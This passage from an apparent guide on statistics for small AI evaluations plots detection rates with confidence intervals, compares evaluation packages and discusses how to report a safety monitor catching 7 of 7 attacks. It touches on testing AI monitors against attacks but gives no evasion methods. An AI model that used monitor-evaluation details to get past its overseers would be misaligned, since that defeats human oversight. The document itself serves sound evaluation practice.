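rates, below, above = [], [], []
for k in caught:
    ci = binomtest(k, n).proportion_ci(method="exact")
    rates.append(k / n)
    below.append(k / n - ci.low)
    above.append(ci.high - k / n)

plt.errorbar(names, rates, yerr=[below, above], fmt="o", capsize=4)
plt.ylim(0, 1.05)
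plt.ylabel("Share of attacks caught")
plt.show()
```

The error bar for the new monitor now extends 41 percentage points down and does not extend up. Labeling the data points "7 of 7" and "4 of 7" keeps the sample size visible when someone copies the chart into a slide without its caption.

Arawjo prefers a gradient plot, which shades nested intervals at 68, 90, 95 and 99 percent confidence, with the wider intervals fainter. It has no dot for the average, because a dot encourages people to read the result as a single number. With the Wilson method, the bands for 7 of 7 would all start at 100 percent and extend down to 88, 72, 65 and 51 percent. This suits a perfect score because the reader sees confidence fade gradually instead of stopping at one limit. However, numbers are easier to read from an ordinary error bar, and most readers already know it.

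### What the software can fill in

Two Python packages from 2026 automate much of the calculation. In *evalci*, Chandrahas (2026) argues that the statistics for evaluations have long existed, but most authors didn't use them because they had to assemble them by hand. The package reads a table with one row per test item, or the output files of two common evaluation frameworks. For right-or-wrong scores, it offers both the Wilson interval, which is 65 to 100 percent for 7 of 7, and the exact interval, which is 59 to 100 percent. It can also summarize a comparison in a line of text with the difference, its interval, the p-value and the number of items. The default output includes the sample size, which is probably the package's most useful feature for small evaluations because an author has to delete the number to leave it out.

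The comparison also works with seven shared items. For 12 items or fewer, evalci's permutation test goes through every way of swapping the two models' results. With 7 of 7 against 4 of 7, the test gives a p-value of 0.25, the same as McNemar's exact test.

Its bootstrap functions are less safe after a perfect score. Chandrahas advises users whose items are correlated to use the clustered interval, which resamples whole groups of related items. Like any bootstrap interval, it has zero width when every item is a success. A team that repeated one attack seven times and followed this advice would replace a usable interval with one of zero width. The interval for a difference between two models is also a bootstrap, so for two scores of 7 of 7 on the same items it would show a difference of exactly zero, with no uncertainty. The Wilson limits for the same tie allow a difference of up to 35 points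 in either direction.

Evalstats, Arawjo's package, makes more of the decisions for the user. The user supplies a spreadsheet of results, and the package picks an interval and a test based on the type of data, the sample size and the number of systems. It prints intervals, gradient plots and a plain-language summary, and it groups systems that the data can't separate as "tied" instead of ranking them. If the spreadsheet has a column for repeated runs, the package also reports how much the results vary between runs of the same item. It prints no statistics for fewer than 15 items, so a team with 7 of 7 has to calculate its interval elsewhere.

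Neither package can generate the whole sentence. They can calculate a p-value or group results by scenario if the user records the scenarios, but the people who ran the evaluation have to report whether they discarded a run, tried nine other versions or wrote the attacks after seeing how the monitor works. For seven episodes, those facts can matter more than the choice of interval.

### Objections to reporting an interval

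Intervals can clutter a headline or a short abstract, and people who need a quick answer may not understand "exact 95% confidence interval". The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) points out that evaluation results increasingly inform certification, regulation and insurance, and asks NIST to acknowledge readers without technical training. A plain sentence can convey the uncertainty to them: "The monitor caught all 7 attacks, but a test this small can't rule out that it misses one in three." A title or a slide can omit the interval if it gives the count. Lack of space is never a good reason to omit the sample size, since "Caught 7 of 7" is shorter than "achieved 100 percent accuracy".

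An interval is worth reporting alongside the count, although others say the count is enough because anyone can calculate the interval from it. That is reasonable for an audience of statisticians, and if there is room for only one, the count is the better choice. But most readers won't do the calculation, and seven successes in a row feel more convincing than they are. The author can do it for every reader in seconds. A bare count can also mislead when runs are related, as with the 100 of 100 that came from 20 questions. To calculate an interval, the author at least has to decide what the sample size is.

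An interval alone is not enough either. For a perfect score, a reader can recover the sample size from the lower Wilson limit $L$:

$$n = \frac{z^2 L}{1-L}$$

For a lower limit of 0.646 and $z = 1.96$, this gives 7 episodes. But the calculation works only if the paper names the method. A reader who assumed that 0.646 came from an exact interval would get 8.4, which isn't a possible number of episodes.

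The objection about false precision is harder to answer, because a confidence interval measures the error from random sampling, and people who run small evaluations rarely sample at random. They use the attacks they happened to think of, or the incidents they happened to hear about. An interval of 59 to 100 percent then describes an imaginary population of similar cases. If real attackers are more skilled than the team, the monitor's true rate in use could be far below 59 percent, and the interval may reassure readers who would rightly have doubted a bare "7 of 7".

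This is a good reason to limit what the interval supports, but not to leave it out. Even if the seven attacks were a random sample of real ones, the result would be compatible with a true detection rate of 59 percent, and attacks chosen for convenience don't justify more certainty than a random sample would. The interval can therefore show that "the monitor almost never misses an attack" goes beyond the evidence. It can't show that the monitor will catch at least 59 percent of real attacks, because that depends on how well the seven represent them.

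The team can make this clear by adding, "We calculated the interval as if our seven attacks were a random sample of similar attacks, which they were not." It should then describe where the attacks came from, so readers can judge how far the result might apply to their own situation. If the team can't describe a wider set of attacks that its seven might represent, it should drop the general success rate and report only which attacks the monitor caught.
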